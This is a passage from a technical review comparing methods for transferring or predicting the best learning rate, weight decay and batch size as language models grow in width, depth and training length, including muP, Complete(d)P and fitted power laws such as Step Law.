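The assumption of full alignment also fails. A layer's output changes by about n^ρ · η, where n is the width, η is the learning rate, and ρ is 1 for full alignment and 1/2 for none. Widening a layer from 256 to 4,096 therefore requires dividing the learning rate by 16 if ρ = 1, by 8 if ρ = 3/4, and by 4 if ρ = 1/2. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, measured ρ during training and found that it started high, fell quickly and settled at about 0.5 to 0.6. Kosson and colleagues also saw alignment drop after a short initial period. Kalra and Barkeshli, citing earlier measurements, describe alignment as rising from its random value but staying well below full. These accounts differ on how alignment changes over time, but none supports ρ = 1 for most of training.

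Even if every assumption held, equal movement in every layer would not by itself imply the same best learning rate. Kosson and colleagues call that inference a heuristic without guarantees.

### A proof for linear networks

Hayou (2026) proved the inference for a simple case in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP*. The network is a chain of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. Plain gradient descent trains the hidden matrices on a fixed dataset to minimize squared error, while the first and last layers stay at their random starting values.

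After one step, each of the L trained matrices equals its starting value minus η times a gradient. Multiplying them together makes the network's output a polynomial in η of degree L. Hayou shows that under muP every coefficient above the first power vanishes as the width grows, so the output becomes linear in η and the loss becomes a parabola with a single lowest point. For one training example with target y and normalized squared input length k, the output after the step approaches ηLky. It matches y when

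η = 1/(Lk)

This value does not depend on the width. With four trained layers and k = 1, the best learning rate is 0.25 for any sufficiently wide network. The theorem also shows that the gap between the best rate at width n and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so going from width 256 to 4,096 should cut the gap to a quarter or less. With the standard starting weights for the output layer and no scaling of the learning rate, the best one-step rate instead goes to zero as the network widens.

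After two or more steps, the higher powers of η no longer vanish, and the best learning rate has no simple formula. Hayou proves that the polynomial still converges to a fixed limit as the width grows. If a single learning rate minimizes the limiting loss, the best rate at finite width converges to it. The result holds for any fixed number of steps, but it doesn't show how fast the best rate converges, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a width of 2,000 units is enough.

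The theorem does not cover Adam, weight decay, attention or training runs that lengthen with width. Hayou also trained nonlinear networks with Adam on synthetic data for up to 100 steps, and the best learning rate again changed little with width. These experiments suggest that the result holds beyond the cases the theorem covers, though 100 steps is a tiny fraction of a language model's training.

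### Sixteen versions between the standard rule and muP

Real training violates muP's assumptions, so its practical success needs another explanation. To look for one, Kalra and Barkeshli tested combinations of the four choices that distinguish muP from their standard rule: the embedding's learning rate, the learning rate of the normalization gains, the starting size of the output weights, and the attention scale. They trained all 16 combinations with eight values of weight decay at widths from 128 to 2,048, or up to about a billion parameters, and swept the learning rate in each case. Each run used about 10 billion tokens of educational web text.

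To compare the versions, they fitted a formula in which the best loss, the best learning rate and the curvature of the loss around that rate all change smoothly with width. They then measured how closely the formula matched the actual losses, what loss each version approached at infinite width, and whether a given error in the learning rate raised the loss by more or less as models grew.

The standard rule did better than its reputation suggests. Its best learning rate approached a finite value, as muP's did, and its projected loss at infinite width was only slightly worse. Its main defect was noise near the best learning rate, where training was unstable and the loss curves were jagged, so the prediction error was about three times muP's. A developer who tunes a small model under the standard rule may therefore be choosing a learning rate from a loss curve shaped partly by chance instability.

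Changing only the embedding's learning rate removed most of this defect. With a constant embedding rate, the otherwise standard version matched muP on all three measures. Slowing the embedding's learning in muP brought the instability back. A rate proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, is 16 times lower at width 2,048 than at width 128, although an embedding lookup doesn't require this reduction.

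When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the embedding layer's learning rate partway through a muP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and the increase was larger the earlier they made the change. Raising the rate early in a standard run removed the instabilities. It is odd that training one layer too slowly should make the whole network unstable, and they explain it only partly, by arguing that no earlier layer can compensate for a poorly trained first one. In small convolutional networks for images, raising the first layer's learning rate also removed most of the drift in the best learning rate.

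The other three changes did less, or did harm on their own:

- The smaller starting output weights made almost no difference to the standard version, probably because the warmup at the start of training corrects for them.
- Faster normalization gains in the standard version raised the prediction error about tenfold, though that version also had the lowest projected loss at infinite width.
- Using muP's attention scale without its other changes made errors in the learning rate costlier at larger widths. So did removing it from muP.

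The parts of muP therefore interact, so a developer cannot judge each one separately. A model that shares one matrix between its embedding and output layers also needs an extra 1/n factor on its output. These results come from one random seed per configuration, one dataset and a fixed depth, so the small differences between versions are less certain than the effect of the embedding.

### Weight decay after the first steps

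Kosson and colleagues explain muP's success differently. They start from several groups' observation that learning rates transfer well under muP only if the developer also changes the weight decay in a particular way.

AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight decay. Updates make the weights grow, decay makes them shrink, and after a while the two balance. At that point the size of the weights is proportional to √(η/λ). Each update is proportional to η, so its size relative to the weights is

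η / √(η/λ) = √(ηλ)

Late in training, then, only the product ηλ sets how fast the weights change in relative terms.

In the earlier example, a model is widened 16-fold and η falls from 0.004 to 0.00025. If λ stays at 0.1, the product ηλ also falls 16-fold, and the relative updates shrink to a quarter of their size, which is the scaling muP's theory requires. If the developer instead raises λ to 1.6, the product stays at 0.0004 and the relative updates are equal at both widths. Practitioners call this independent weight decay. Although it cancels muP's adjustment, it is the version that keeps the best settings fixed in practice.

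To find out why, Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models on 20 billion tokens and measured how much each step changed a layer's output. That change equals the relative update to the weights multiplied by an alignment ratio, which compares how well the update lines up with the inputs to how well the weights do. muP assumes that this ratio grows with the square root of the width, so it should be four times as large at 16 times the width. The measured ratio matched this assumption at the start of training but soon fell to about 1 at both widths. After that, equal changes in output required equal relative updates, which independent weight decay produced.

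Large batches help to explain the fall. When a step averages gradients over B tokens, each token's output is changed by its own gradient and by those of the other tokens. If the gradients are unrelated, the combined effect of the other tokens is about √(B/n) times the token's own effect, where n is the width. With about a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, that ratio is about 23, so the alignment between an input and its own update hardly matters. muP's derivation, however, assumes a width much larger than the batch. Early in training, the alignment stays high because the gradients of different tokens resemble one another.

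On this account, muP's smaller learning rate matters mainly at the start, before the weights have reached their balance. It works as an extra warmup. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, the relative updates with muP's scaling, divided by those without it, equal

s(t) = 1 / √(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηλ)^(2t))

after t steps, where m is the increase in width. For m = 16 and ηλ = 0.0004, this ratio is 0.06 at the start, 0.17 after 2,500 steps, 0.42 after 5,000 and 0.78 after 7,500. Real runs reached balance sooner than the formula predicts.

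If the account is right, an ordinary warmup should be able to replace muP's scaling. Kosson and colleagues removed the scaling and tried several warmups in its place. Linear warmups over 10% or 50% of training transferred poorly. An exponential warmup starting at 1/16 of the usual rate transferred well, although it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. ResNet image networks needed no extra warmup.

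### Do the two explanations conflict?

Kosson and colleagues credit weight decay and warmup, while Kalra and Barkeshli credit the embedding. Much of the apparent conflict arises because each team removed a different part of muP. Kosson and colleagues changed the learning rates of the hidden and output weights and kept the embedding's rate constant. Kalra and Barkeshli changed the embedding's rate and kept the 1/n rule for hidden weights. Each team can be right about the part of muP it tested.

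Kalra and Barkeshli always used the independent form of weight decay, holding ηλ constant as width changed, and varied only its strength. With every model trained for the same number of steps, a moderate amount made the losses easier to predict, but stronger decay steadily raised the projected loss at infinite width. Weight decay also could not fix the least stable versions, and at least one stable version transferred reliably without it. So weight decay does not seem necessary for transfer, but if a developer uses it, how they scale it matters a good deal. Kosson and colleagues likewise found that learning rates transfer to some extent without weight decay, because the weights then keep growing until the relative updates hardly depend on the learning rate.

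Kalra and Barkeshli repeated the comparison with 20 tokens per parameter, so that larger models trained for longer. This is roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The penalty in projected loss disappeared for most versions. But the best learning rate now drifted down as width grew, and stronger weight decay made transfer more fragile. Independent weight decay removes the same fraction of each weight at every step, so a run with 256 times as many steps applies 256 times as much decay in total.

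Dividing ηλ by n² would keep the total the same. When Kalra and Barkeshli tried this, the best rate drifted less, but the shape of the loss curve around it began to change with width. They see no basic reason why the total should stay constant, and they leave open which rule is right. A rule validated only on runs of equal length may therefore fail for frontier models, whose training data grow with their size.

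### Depth

muP says nothing about adding layers. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running signal, so the changes from all L layers accumulate. A common remedy multiplies each block's output by L^(−α), with α between 1/2 and 1. For the total change to stay near 1, each layer may contribute only about 1/L. Under Adam, a block's change is roughly proportional to the learning rate, which gives

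L^(−α) · η ≈ 1/L, and so η ≈ L^(α − 1)

With four times as many layers, setting α = 1 divides each block's output by 4 and leaves the learning rate unchanged, while α = 1/2 halves both.

The Depth-muP rule uses α = 1/2, on the grounds that this lets different layers learn more varied features. CompleteP, a later rule that Dey and colleagues published in 2025, uses α = 1. According to Shigida and colleagues, Dey's team observed transfer across depth at α = 1 but not at 1/2, and argued that only α = 1 stops the network from becoming nearly linear in each layer's weights.

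Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found that hyperparameters transfer at both α = 1/2 and α = 1, and that α = 1/2 gave a slightly lower loss for their largest model. They also noticed that the public code for CompleteP sets one of Adam's hyperparameters differently from what CompleteP recommends, which might account for part of the disagreement. Transfer at α = 1 is better supported, since no one in this exchange disputes it.

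A third rule lowers the learning rate much faster as depth grows. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a rate proportional to depth^(−3/2) for convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers, counting each transformer block as two units of depth. Quadrupling the depth therefore cuts the learning rate to an eighth, whereas CompleteP would leave it unchanged. The derivation considers the first step of plain gradient descent and scales each block's starting weights instead of its output. A learning-rate exponent is therefore meaningful only with its accompanying optimizer and other scalings, and a developer who combines one rule's exponent with another's multipliers may get the benefit of neither.

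### Batch size and training length

Mlodozeniec and colleagues cover width, depth, batch size and number of tokens with one rule, Complete(d)P. For batch size, the rule assumes that the gradient in each step is mostly noise. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which is then about the size σ of the noise. With learning rate η and true gradient g, each step therefore adds a drift of about ηg/σ and a random movement of about η. Over k steps, the drift adds up to about kηg/σ and the random movements to about η√k.

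If the batch grows fourfold while the number of tokens stays the same, σ halves and only k/4 steps remain. Doubling η keeps both totals unchanged:

- random movement: 2η · √(k/4) = η√k
- drift: (k/4) · 2η · g/(σ/2) = kηg/σ

The learning rate η and the weight decay λ both grow as the square root of the batch size, which keeps the total weight decay, ηλk, the same. In the experiments, the best values of both carried over only with this correction. The approximation should fail once the batch is so large that noise no longer dominates.

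The best settings did not carry over to longer training either. With the batch size fixed, the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so Complete(d)P divides both the learning rate and the weight decay by that square root. A developer can instead increase the batch size in proportion to the tokens, which keeps the number of steps the same. The best learning rate hardly changed in that case. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters and the batch size is fixed, Complete(d)P's rule makes ηλ fall as 1/n², the scaling that reduced the drift for Kalra and Barkeshli. The rule also lowers the learning rate, which Kalra and Barkeshli did not try.

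The exponent for training length is less certain than the exponent for width. Shigida and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as the cube root of the number of tokens, and judged a square-root rule too steep. For a run 256 times as long, the square-root rule divides the learning rate by 16, and the cube-root rule divides it by about 6.3. This 2.5-fold difference is one reason some developers prefer to fit the exponent on their own runs.

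The best shape for the learning rate schedule also changes with training length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 schedules in which the learning rate could only stay level or step down, and compared the best ones at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. Ending at a low rate improves the final result, but a high rate makes more progress before that. Even a perfect rule for the peak learning rate would therefore not transfer the schedule's shape.

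### Separate settings for each type of layer

muP already gives different layers different learning rates, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues asked whether each type of layer should also have its own tuned values. Using a proxy model with 50 million parameters, trained on 1.6 billion tokens, they searched over learning rates, weight decay, starting weights and Adam's other settings for 13 types of module, such as attention weights and normalization gains.

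Ordinary random search worked badly. The learning rate at which training broke down differed by orders of magnitude between modules, and the boundary between stable and unstable settings had a complicated shape. Most runs failed when the search ranges were wide, but narrower ranges could miss the optimum. A local search, which repeatedly sampled near the best configuration found so far, did better.

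To keep the search manageable, the team assigned a multiplier to each module type and each depth, then multiplied the two. With 10 module types and 24 layers, this would mean tuning 34 numbers instead of 240. Searching further with a separate learning rate for every module in every layer brought virtually no improvement.

At the proxy's size, a model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training as one with separate settings to reach the same loss. The team then transferred both sets of values, without further tuning, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times the compute. The model with separate settings still reached the same loss faster. The paper gives the speedup as 27% in one place and 1.32 times in another.

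The advantage survived a large jump in scale but shrank considerably. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not know whether the transfer is imperfect or whether separate settings simply matter less in large models. For learning rates, they checked that a slice through the loss surface kept its shape as width and depth grew. The transferred settings beat the shared ones at 1.3 billion parameters, but they may not have been the best available, because nobody repeated the search over the full set of values at that scale.

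### When the architecture changes

A rule derived for one architecture may not work for another. The normalized transformer, or nGPT, rescales its weight vectors and internal signals to length 1 throughout training, which removes the need for weight decay and warmup. Several of its settings already depend on model size, but Shigida and colleagues found that its best learning rate still shifted with width and training length, although it transferred fairly well across depth.

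Part of the correction follows from the normalization. In an ordinary transformer, each number in a token's vector is about 1 in size, so a change of η in each has the same relative effect at any width. In nGPT, the whole vector has length 1. Changing each of its n numbers by η moves it by η√n, so the embedding's learning rate has to fall as 1/√n.

For the hidden weights, Shigida and colleagues used measured alignment. The exponent ρ changed during training, but averaged about 3/4 when they gave more weight to steps where the loss fell fastest, a choice they concede is not obviously right. A model 16 times as wide then needs its hidden learning rate divided by 8 and its embedding rate divided by 4. With these rates, the best learning rate stayed almost fixed from 0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters, whereas it drifted slightly under muP's 1/n rule, the standard for the older architecture.

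For hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space layers, the tailored rule did worse than the original muP. State-space layers carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every pair of tokens. They violate the conditions of muP's theory, and earlier work had derived special learning rates for them. Seo and colleagues compared the special rule with the original muP on seven architectures at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. With the original muP, the best learning rate was the same at every width for all seven, but with the special rule it changed with width in all six that contained state-space layers.

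The likely reason is that the special rule corrects for differences in gradient size between components, which Adam already divides out. Its derivation also assumed that the layers' internal state grows with the model, while common implementations keep the state's size fixed. A new architecture therefore does not always need a new rule, and a theoretically correct adjustment can do harm if the optimizer already makes it.

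The main hybrid sweep tested learning rates about a factor of three apart, and the loss was nearly flat between half and one and a half times the best value, so a modest drift could have gone unnoticed. Those runs also lasted only 2,000 steps. The best learning rate again did not shift in longer sweeps, including one at 1.24 billion parameters, or in tests on Nemotron-H, a hybrid design from Nvidia. The optimizer mattered more. Transfer also held with Sophia, which normalizes each weight's update separately as Adam does, but it failed under the scaling recommended for Muon, which normalizes whole matrices.

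Developers often check an implementation of muP by training models of several widths for a few steps and confirming that their internal signals stay the same size. Every rule that Seo and colleagues tried on hybrid models failed this check, including the one that transferred. The check can therefore reject a rule that works for a new architecture. Sweeping the learning rate at several model sizes to see whether the optimum moves is more reliable.

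## Fitted laws for settings that change with scale

A developer can fit a formula to how a network's best settings change with scale, instead of rescaling the network to keep those settings constant. This does not require a theory of why the best settings change, but the developer has to run sweeps at several scales and assume that the trend continues beyond the largest one.

### From sweeps to a power law

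Most later work follows a procedure that Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, applied to the learning rate. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 billion tokens. For each length they tried five learning rates, each double the last, and then added more near the best one. Plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate η, the final losses lay almost exactly on a parabola:

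L(η) = a(log η)² + b log η + c

The parabola fitted to each learning-rate sweep, with quadratic coefficient a and linear coefficient b, has its lowest point at log η = −b/(2a). This point can fall between the tested rates, so each sweep needs only a handful of runs. Fitting a straight line through these lowest points on log axes gives a power law, η\* = K · D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens.

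For a model with 50 million parameters, the best learning rates were 0.00154, 0.00098 and 0.00061 at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens. Each doubling of the tokens divided the best rate by about 1.6, so β was about 0.67. Extending this trend to 400 billion tokens gives 0.00024, and the measured best rate was 0.00021. The best rate at 100 billion tokens would have been nearly three times too high. At 125 million parameters, the same kind of prediction was less accurate, about a third too high.

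To include the number of parameters N, Bjorck and colleagues fitted

η\* = K · N^(−α) · D^(−β)

to models with 760 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and found α = 0.23 and β = 0.32. The formula also predicted the best rates of a 7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit. They excluded smaller models because β itself changed with size. It was 0.70 at 50 million parameters, 0.65 at 125 million, 0.38 at 350 million, and 0.32 at 760 million and 1.3 billion. (It rose again to 0.42 at 2.7 billion, where they had fewer training lengths.) A developer who measured β on the smallest model, then used it to extend a large model's training a hundredfold, would set the learning rate almost six times lower than an exponent of 0.32 implies.

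### Five published laws

In an influential early law from 2024, the developers of DeepSeek LLM, a Chinese open model, fitted the best learning rate and batch size to total training compute C, roughly 6ND operations. *Predictable Scale* treats N and D separately and tunes the learning rate and batch size together. Its formula, known as Step Law, came out of a project that trained about 3,700 models. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) fits a quantity that combines learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The most recent of the five comes from *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which studies mixture-of-experts models. These contain many parallel subnetworks and send each token through only a few, so most of their parameters are inactive at any moment.

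In the table, η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and B the batch size. The last column gives the best learning rate after parameters and tokens both grow tenfold, as a fraction of its earlier value.

| Source | Fitted law | Batch size | Fitted on | Largest test | After tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | η ∝ C^(−0.125) | ∝ C^0.327 | Two small models | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (by the Step Law team) | 0.56 |
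| Bjorck and colleagues | η ∝ N^(−0.23) · D^(−0.32) | Fixed at 0.5 million tokens | 0.76 to 2.7 billion parameters, 25 to 200 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.28 |
| *Predictable Scale* | η ∝ N^(−0.713) · D^0.307 | ∝ D^0.571 | 0.06 to 0.54 billion parameters, 2 to 20 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.39 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | B/(ηλD) ∝ (D/N)^(−0.52) | ∝ D^0.38 | 0.11 to 1.7 billion parameters, 2 to 194 billion tokens | 3.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.24 for ηλ, if the batch grows too |
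| Zhou and colleagues | η ∝ N^(−0.222) · D^(−0.351) | Fixed at 4 million tokens | 0.55 to 3 billion total parameters, 80 to 220 billion tokens | 12 billion total parameters, 500 billion tokens | 0.27 |

The laws' exponents differ more than the values in the last column. If parameters and tokens grow together, three of the four laws for the learning rate alone reduce the best rate to between 0.27 and 0.39 of its original value. If only the tokens grow tenfold, the best rate halves under the law from Bjorck and colleagues but doubles under Step Law.

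The Step Law team compared several laws by training 120 models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, each with a different combination of learning rate and batch size. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest the team found, while the two other laws it tested from the table gave losses about 0.9% above the lowest. Step Law also came within 0.25% of the lowest loss on three other data mixtures, including one that was 57% code, and within 0.5% on mixture-of-experts models. But the team used its own learning-rate schedule throughout, which put laws fitted under other schedules at a disadvantage.

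### Why more tokens raise the best rate in one law and lower it in another

Much of the disagreement comes from the batch size. Under Step Law, the batch size grows with the number of training tokens, and larger batches allow higher learning rates. Bjorck and colleagues kept the batch at half a million tokens in most of their runs. When they doubled it for one model, the best learning rate was higher, but it still fell with longer training at about the same pace as with the smaller batch.

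The two laws can be roughly compared by converting Step Law to a constant batch size. If the best learning rate is proportional to the batch size, as the work of Bergsma and colleagues implies when weight decay is fixed, Step Law's exponent on tokens becomes 0.307 − 0.571 = −0.26, close to the −0.32 of Bjorck and colleagues. If the best rate grows only as the square root of the batch size, as in Complete(d)P, the exponent becomes 0.307 − 0.286 = 0.02, and the best rate hardly depends on tokens. The batch size therefore accounts for about half to nine-tenths of the gap between the two laws' exponents.

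The best peak learning rate also depends on how the schedule ends. Bjorck and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, so a higher peak also meant a higher final rate. The Step Law team used a fixed final rate of 0.00001. In a comparison at 1 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens, they found that ending at a tenth of the peak instead lowered the best peak. Zhou and colleagues fitted their law to losses from before any decay. Since decay usually helps runs with high learning rates most, their law may underestimate the best rate for a finished model.

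Predictions of the best learning rate can differ widely, as they do for Llama-1, an open model from Meta. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 1 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Bjorck and colleagues swept the learning rate on the same design at up to 100 billion tokens, using batches of 4 million tokens, and extrapolated to a best rate of 0.000115. Step Law gives about 0.0008 for the same run, with almost the same batch size. Meta's rate was therefore 2.6 times too high by the first estimate and nearly three times too low by the second.

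At 100 billion tokens, Step Law predicts a learning rate of 0.0004, while the measured best was 0.00023. The gap grows from less than twofold to sevenfold as tokens increase, because Step Law's prediction rises and the other law's falls. For a schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, the lower estimate has better support because it extrapolates only in tokens, by a factor of ten, while Step Law extrapolates fiftyfold in tokens and about twelvefold in model size.

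### Whether model size matters once the tokens are fixed

The best batch size appears to depend on the number of training tokens rather than on compute. The DeepSeek formula sets batch size from compute, so it gives larger models larger batches, but Step Law and the law from Bergsma and colleagues use only tokens. When Bergsma and colleagues plotted the best batch size against compute, models of different sizes fell on separate, roughly parallel lines. When they plotted it against tokens, all the models fell close to one line. A team that always increases model size and dataset size together would see a clean law in compute whichever of the two was responsible, so it could not tell which one was.

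*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) connects this result to noise in the gradient. The useful batch size depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient, which changes mainly as training progresses, not as the model widens.

The result also follows from some simple loss formulas. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) splits tokens into training steps and batch size, fits a law for the loss, and derives the best batch size from it instead of fitting the best values directly. To see how such a derivation works, let the loss include a penalty a/S^p for taking only S steps and a penalty b/B^q for using batches of size B. Since S = D/B, the two penalties add up to

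a(B/D)^p + b/B^q

The sum is lowest when the batch size is proportional to D^(p/(p+q)), where D is the number of tokens. The best batch size doesn't depend on model size, because the penalty for model size is a separate term. If p and q were equal, the best batch size would grow as the square root of the number of tokens.

The fitted exponents for batch size still differ, at 0.571 in Step Law and 0.38 in the work of Bergsma and colleagues. Over a thousandfold increase in tokens, the predicted batch sizes diverge by a factor of almost four. The Step Law team kept weight decay at 0.1 in every run, whereas Bergsma and colleagues retuned it for most batch sizes and found that small batches then differed little in loss, which makes the exact optimum hard to locate.

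All the laws that separate N from D give larger models lower learning rates, but the exponent on N ranges from −0.22 to −0.71. The exponent depends partly on how the models grow. muP makes the learning rate of hidden layers proportional to 1/width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the rate falls as N^(−1/3). If only the width grows, the rate falls as N^(−1/2). Bergsma and colleagues point out that an earlier study, which did not use muP, fitted an exponent of about −1/3.

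### The averaging timescale of AdamW

A law for the learning rate alone also depends on the weight decay that the developer happened to choose. At each step, AdamW changes a weight w according to

w_new = (1 − ηλ) · w_old − η · u

where u is the normalized gradient. The last term can be written as ηλ · (−u/λ), which makes the formula a moving average. Each new update enters with a share of ηλ, and all earlier ones fade by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. A run has D/B steps, so the average covers a fraction of the run equal to

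τ = B/(ηλD)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the average covers about the last 10,000 steps. A run that processes 20 billion tokens in batches of 1 million has 20,000 steps, so τ is 0.5.

Doubling the learning rate η and halving the weight decay λ leaves τ unchanged. Two teams that agree on the best τ but fix weight decay at 0.1 and 0.05 could therefore report best learning rates that differ by a factor of two. The product ηλ can follow a simpler law than either setting alone because it determines how long the final weights retain each update.

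Bergsma and colleagues tested this on a 610-million-parameter model. As the batch size grew 32-fold, the best averaging time τ stayed about the same, so the best weight decay rose in proportion to the batch size. The learning rate could not rise in the same way because training became unstable above a certain value. A law fitted to the learning rate alone may therefore reflect both the best averaging time and a stability limit.

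They also compared tuning only the weight decay with tuning only the learning rate at eight batch sizes. Tuning weight decay gave the lower loss at six of them. At the five smallest batch sizes, the losses differed by at most 0.005, little more than the variation between random seeds. At the largest, tuning weight decay lowered the loss by 0.032, while tuning the learning rate did not help.

The best τ does change with the number of tokens per parameter:

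τ\* ≈ 1.08 · (D/N)^(−0.527)

For a model with 1 billion parameters, batches of 1 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.001, the formula gives τ = 0.22 when training on 20 billion tokens. That means an average over about 4,500 steps and a best weight decay of 0.22. For 200 billion tokens, the formula gives τ = 0.066, so the average covers about 13,300 steps and the best weight decay drops to 0.075. Ten times as much data therefore cuts ηλ to about a third.

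When Bergsma and colleagues refitted the law to random subsets of their data, the middle 80% of the exponents lay between −0.529 and −0.507. The law also predicted the best τ for a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained at 30 tokens per parameter, which took about 1,000 times the compute of a small run with a similar ratio. The law depends only on tokens per parameter, so this prediction extrapolated far in compute but not in the law's input. All the runs used muP and the same dataset.

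If parameters and tokens grow together and the batch size is fixed, both this law and Complete(d)P make ηλ inversely proportional to the number of steps. If only the tokens grow, training on ten times as many divides ηλ by about three under the law from Bergsma and colleagues, but by ten under Complete(d)P. The choice between them matters most for small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models this way because they are cheaper to run.

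### A fitted law against muP transfer

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches by training the same large models with settings from each. To fit the law, they trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million, 1 billion, 2 billion and 3 billion total parameters on about 120 billion tokens. They tried six or seven learning rates per model, between 0.00008 and 0.002.

The learning rate stayed constant after warmup, so each run gave a usable loss at every token count along the way. The team fitted a curve to the losses of each run,

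L(D) = L₀ + A · D^(−γ)

and extended it to 220 billion tokens. They then fitted a parabola in the log learning rate at every 10 billion tokens from 80 to 220 billion, and a power law to the lowest points:

η\* ∝ N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509)

Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold multiplies the best learning rate by 10^(−0.5728), or about 0.27. At 120 billion tokens, the best rate fell from 0.000875 for the smallest model to 0.00059 for the 3-billion-parameter one. The published formula's exponents agree with the reported rates, but its constant, 38.4588, presumably applies to units other than raw counts of parameters and tokens. With raw counts, the formula gives only about 0.00006 for the smallest model, which is below every rate the team tested.

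Extrapolating the loss curves worked well near the best learning rate. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 120 billion tokens predicted a loss of 2.066 at 500 billion tokens, close to the measured 2.070. Extrapolation failed at the lowest learning rate, where the loss had not yet begun to level off.

For the transfer approach, the team tuned the learning rate and the size of the initial weights on proxy models with 2 billion total parameters. They then scaled these settings up using muP and Complete(d)P's rules for depth, weight decay and training length. With each approach, they trained a model with 4 billion total parameters (0.53 billion active per token) and one with 12 billion (1.3 billion active), each on 500 billion tokens.

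The models with the fitted learning rate scored higher throughout training at both sizes on MMLU, a four-choice test covering 57 subjects, and CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese. The team then trained the smaller pair on another 100 billion tokens of high-quality text while lowering the learning rate. After this, the model with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, compared with 42.2% for the other model, and 42.8% on CMMLU, compared with 40.6%.

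This is direct evidence that a fitted law can beat muP transfer in a fairly large run. It is weaker evidence about why, because the two recipes also differed in starting weights, in the learning rates of individual layers and in the rule for training length. The width doubled from the 2-billion-parameter proxy to the 12-billion-parameter model, so muP halved the learning rate of the hidden weights. The fitted law divides the rate by only 1.5 for the same change in size. The square-root rule for training length also lowers the rate faster than an exponent of 0.35 would. The transferred rates may therefore have been too low. If so, a gentler scaling rule could have closed the gap, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

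Their explanation is that newer architectures no longer need muP to keep internal signals from growing with width. Their models used QK-norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors in attention. Internal signals in these models did not grow with width even under the standard parameterization, although attention scores did without QK-norm, as muP's theory predicts. This could explain why muP gave no benefit, but not why it did worse. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used QK-norm, and their muP-based rules transferred well.

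The test also extrapolated only a fairly short way beyond the fitted data. The 12-billion-parameter model was four times the size of the largest model in the fit, and its 500-billion-token training run was 2.3 times as long as the longest. If both exponents were wrong by 0.05 in the same direction, the predicted learning rate would be off by only about 12%. The team swept five learning rates at 4 billion parameters but none at 12 billion, so it is unknown whether the predicted rate was the best one at that size.

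### muP for width and a fitted law for tokens

A developer can also combine the two approaches. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses muP to handle width and fits a law only for training length, which avoids separate sweeps at several model sizes. The paper applies this method to a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion total parameters, 17 billion active per token, trained on 10 trillion tokens.

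They first checked that the two parts were compatible. Under muP, models with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters had nearly the same loss curves around the best learning rate, at every length from 40 to 100 billion tokens. They then trained a 10.8-billion-parameter proxy, a quarter as wide as the final model, on about 500 billion tokens at five learning rates. To imitate learning-rate decay without running it, they averaged the weights from recent checkpoints. The best learning rates between 255 and 502 billion tokens followed a power law, which they extrapolated to get 0.000385 for 10 trillion tokens.

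The final run took 98 times as much compute as the five proxy runs combined. Its loss had no spikes, and the model performed well for its compute. This shows that the predicted rate was usable, but a somewhat higher or lower rate might have done better. Kim and colleagues note that a sweep at that scale was infeasible. They used Muon instead of AdamW and batches of 32 million tokens, so the numbers may not carry over to other recipes.

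### Does each part of a model need its own learning rate?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a clear benefit from separate settings for each type of layer, but Zhou and colleagues found almost none from separate learning rates. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Mlodozeniec and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Dense | Mixture of experts |
| Settings tuned | Learning rates, weight decay, starting weights and others | Learning rates only |
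| Groups | 13 types of module, some also tuned by depth | 4: embedding, output layer, router with experts, and the rest |
| Search | All groups together, near the best settings so far | One group at a time |
| Schedule | Cosine decay | Constant after warmup |
| Scale of the search | 50 million parameters, 1.6 billion tokens | 0.55 to 4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens |
| Result | 2.3 times faster at that scale, about 1.3 times faster at 1.3 billion parameters | Loss curves within 0.01 at 4 billion parameters |

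Searching one group at a time can miss improvements that require changing several groups together. Using only four groups also leaves out differences between layers at different depths, which accounted for part of the gain in the other study. That study's gain shrank as the models grew, so a smaller gain at 4 billion parameters would not be surprising.

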